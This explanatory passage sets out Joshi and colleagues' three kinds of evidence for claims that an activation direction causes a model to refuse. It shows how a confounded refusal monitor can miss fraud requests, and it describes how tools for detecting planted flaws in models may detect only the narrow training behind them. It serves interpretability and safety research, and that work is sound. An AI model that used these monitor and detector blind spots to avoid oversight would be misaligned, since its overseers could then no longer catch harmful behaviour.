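A researcher might claim that a certain direction in a model's activations makes it refuse harmful requests. Joshi and colleagues separate three questions about such a claim, which need different evidence. Here *y* is whether the model refuses, *h* is the activation, and do(*h* := *h̃*) means that a researcher replaces *h* with a chosen value *h̃*.

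| Question | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Does the activation predict refusal? | *p*(*y* given *h*) differs from *p*(*y*) | Refusal can be read from this layer |
| Does changing it change refusal? | *p*(*y* given do(*h* := *h̃*)) differs from *p*(*y*) | Changes here affect refusal on the tested prompts |
| Would changing it have stopped this particular jailbreak? | The outcome for that same prompt, with the change and everything else held fixed | The change would have worked in this case |

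The third question is easier to answer about a neural network than about a patient, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. But even if the answer to all three is yes, the direction may not be the only cause of refusal, and it may not work on a new kind of jailbreak.

Suppose the researcher tests 50 harmful requests, all about violence, and 50 harmless ones about other things. A direction that represents harm would separate them perfectly, and so would one that represents violence. Adding either might also make the model refuse. The researcher then uses the direction to monitor real conversations. If it represents violence, it will miss a request for help with fraud and flag a history student's question about a battle. Another thousand prompts like the first hundred wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a few about fraud and battles would. In Joshi and colleagues'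 terms, the original data can't identify the concept because harm and violence never vary separately.

Researchers can use their argument to decide what to vary, but not to tell whether the list of variations is complete, because nobody can list every way in which a future model will differ from today's. The argument is still useful as a check on overstatement. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, although this depends on how one reads words such as "encodes".

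When a tool finds a planted flaw, it may be detecting the behaviour or only the narrow training that produced it, and in most benchmarks both are present. When Minder and colleagues separated them by mixing web text into the training data, their own tool largely stopped working. Researchers could also train control models just as narrowly on something harmless and check whether the tool flags them, or plant the same behaviour by several methods, as in *The Model Organism Lottery*.
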